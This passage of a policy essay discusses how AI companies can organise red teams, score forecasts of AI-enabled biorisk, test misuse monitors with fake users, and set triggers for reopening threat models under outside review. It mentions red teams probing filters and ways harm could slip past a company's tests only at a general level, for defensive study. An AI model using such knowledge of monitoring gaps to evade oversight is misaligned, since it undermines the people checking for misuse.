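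Goldstein and Sastry describe three ways to organise red teams for AI. A company can use its own employees, who know the model best but may not know much about the threat. It can hire outside contractors, who bring wider expertise but may have to sign agreements that stop them from speaking publicly. Or an independent body, such as a government institute, can oversee the work and choose the testers. That body could vet a researcher once, rather than have three companies each do it, and could make sure important findings become public. They compare this body to the American insurers' institute that crash-tests cars.

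All three arrangements can still leave the threat model unchanged. If a company asks a red team to get biological weapons advice past a filter, the team will test the filter but not whether the company should be worrying about biological weapons advice. A rival team would instead start with a task such as describing how someone could do serious harm with the model without triggering any of the company's tests. It would need access to monitoring data and to people who know how criminals, soldiers or propagandists work. The company could keep the rival team's scenarios and check each year how many had occurred in real cases.

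### Scored forecasting

Nobody can prove a rating of "low risk" wrong, so scored forecasting replaces such phrases with probabilities for events that will clearly either happen or not happen by a set date. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the measure penalizes overconfidence.

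This method has much better evidence than the others. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. The winning researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions and found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by about 6 to 11%, and that people who worked in teams did better than people who worked alone. Combining many forecasts helped further, especially when the researchers gave more weight to people with good records.

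In the experiment on ACH, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging across groups of two or three achieved most of that further gain. Part of the gain from averaging is mechanical, since averaging random numbers also reduced their error. But averaging the analysts' figures also improved the ranking of the tribes, which didn't happen with random numbers. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*, are optimistic that agencies could substantially improve their judgements. Agencies could start with simple arithmetic like this, which takes little effort.

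Researchers have applied forecasting to AI misuse. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

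Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but testing in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The experts had recorded what such a result would mean before they knew of it, so they couldn't easily dismiss it afterwards. A company that had adopted their forecast would have had to reconsider its threat model at once.

However, nobody will be able to check the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% against events for a very long time. Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which was closer, because the chance of that happening is 86% if the true annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%.

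Forecasts about experiments can be scored much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of the laboratory trial of 153 beginners. Superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful.

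The two studies suggest that forecasters erred in opposite directions. They expected models to take years longer to match virologists on a test than they did, but they also expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory than actually did. Telling forecasters to be more worried in general, or less, would have corrected one error and made the other worse.

The forecasters' estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Convergence is useful when it comes from sharing evidence, but people may just be copying one another. Companies should therefore collect independent forecasts before any discussion, and keep both these and the later forecasts for scoring.

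Developers could ask their staff and outside forecasters questions that will be settled within months. They could ask whether the next model will beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus on OpenAI's troubleshooting test, or whether a model will complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in at least 8 of 10 attempts by June. Questions about how much misuse investigators will find are less suitable, because a weak monitor could miss misuse and make a forecast of "none" appear accurate.

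### What carries over to AI companies

Unlike the analysts who studied Iraq, AI developers can read what users type on their platforms, attack their own filters and sometimes follow a project from the first question to the last. Assumptions checks and tests with fake users should therefore work better for them than for a spy agency studying a foreign government.

A developer has this advantage only on its own platform. It can't see what people do with open-weight models or on its rivals' services. Companies could share descriptions of the misuse they find, including the signs that revealed it, but this wouldn't help with a user who runs a model on a private machine.

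Developers also lack a state's sources and legal powers. In Anthropic's five biology cases, the conversations alone could not show whether the researchers meant harm. An intelligence agency might recruit an informant, and police with a warrant could search the laboratory. Giving a company such powers would be dangerous. A better solution is for authorities to tell the company, whenever they legally can, whether its leads were right. Without that feedback, an investigator might repeat the same mistake for years.

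A new model release can change a pathway in a day. Iraq would have needed years to build the factories that analysts feared, but a criminal group that can't write malware one week may have a model that writes it the next. Past cases and base rates therefore lose their value faster in AI misuse. Other obstacles, such as getting materials or keeping a secret team together, change much more slowly. A threat model should separate assumptions about models, which need checking at each release, from assumptions about the rest of the world, which the company can check less often.

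Forecasts can be scored only against known outcomes, which are much more common for some harms than for others. Fraud and network break-ins produce thousands of confirmed cases a year, so a company could soon learn whether its forecasters are accurate. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that the company would have to score forecasts of laboratory trials and model tests instead. Forecasters who predict those results well may not be as good at estimating the chance of an attack.

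None of the five methods removes an AI company's conflict of interest. Intelligence agencies face political pressure too, but an AI company chooses which attacker to model, runs the tests, owns the traffic data and decides what to publish. Its staff could follow every step of a method and still leave out the explanation that would delay a profitable release. The only real protection is to give someone outside the company access to the evidence and the right to request a second review.

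### When to reopen a threat model, and who decides

A company is more likely to revise a threat model if it decides in advance what would require a revision. These triggers are based on the failures and methods described above.

| Trigger | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| The company is about to release a new model or a powerful new tool | every assumption about what models can do |
| The monitor catches less than an agreed share of fake users, or a test message gets through on any route | all claims based on monitoring, including earlier reports of no misuse |
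| Outsiders confirm a serious case that the monitor missed | the assumption about the actor or the access route that allowed it |
| Investigators find a kind of misuse that was not on the test list | the list, and the way the company drew it up |
| An open-weight model reaches an ability that the company restricts | the assumption that its own safeguards limit who has that ability |
| A test result falls outside the forecasters' range or comes more than a year early | every risk estimate that depended on the forecast |
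| A year passes without any of these | the whole threat model, with a rival team taking part |

Setting the thresholds before the test matters more than the exact numbers. If a company decides that its monitor should catch 80% of fake beginners and it catches 55%, nobody should be able to argue that 55% is good enough because a release is close.

A company should also set conditions for downgrading a threat, or the list will grow until no team can test everything on it. It might test a pathway less often if two good uplift trials with current models find little benefit, the monitor reliably catches fake users, and outside sources report no cases. Any of the triggers could reverse that decision. Practically no finding could have lowered the agencies' estimate on Iraq, and a company that can only add threats would have the same problem.

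Three parties should each be able to reopen the threat model alone: the head of the threat intelligence team, the head of evaluations, and one outside body with access to the test results and monitoring data, such as a government AI institute. The decision shouldn't rest solely with the team that wrote the threat model or with anyone whose bonus depends on the release. In 2002, the Department of Energy's specialists could object to the mainstream view that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges, but they couldn't stop the main estimate from relying on it.

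Reopening a threat model should not automatically halt a release, because people would then hesitate to do it. Reopening one could instead require the company to answer in writing within 30 days, stating which assumptions it has checked, what it found and what it will change. If the trigger concerns a catastrophic harm and a release is imminent, the company should have to answer before the release. The outside body should see the answer and be free to publish its disagreement, leaving out dangerous details.

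An outside body could misuse this power too, or overwhelm a small company with requests. A yearly limit on requests, with an exception for confirmed cases, would prevent most of that. Artner and colleagues also warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking exercises. The outside body should therefore sometimes repeat a test itself, such as by sending its own testers to the platform, unannounced, to pose as beginners.

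Developers of open-weight models need this review before release more than anyone else, because whatever they learn from revising the threat model afterwards can change only the next model.
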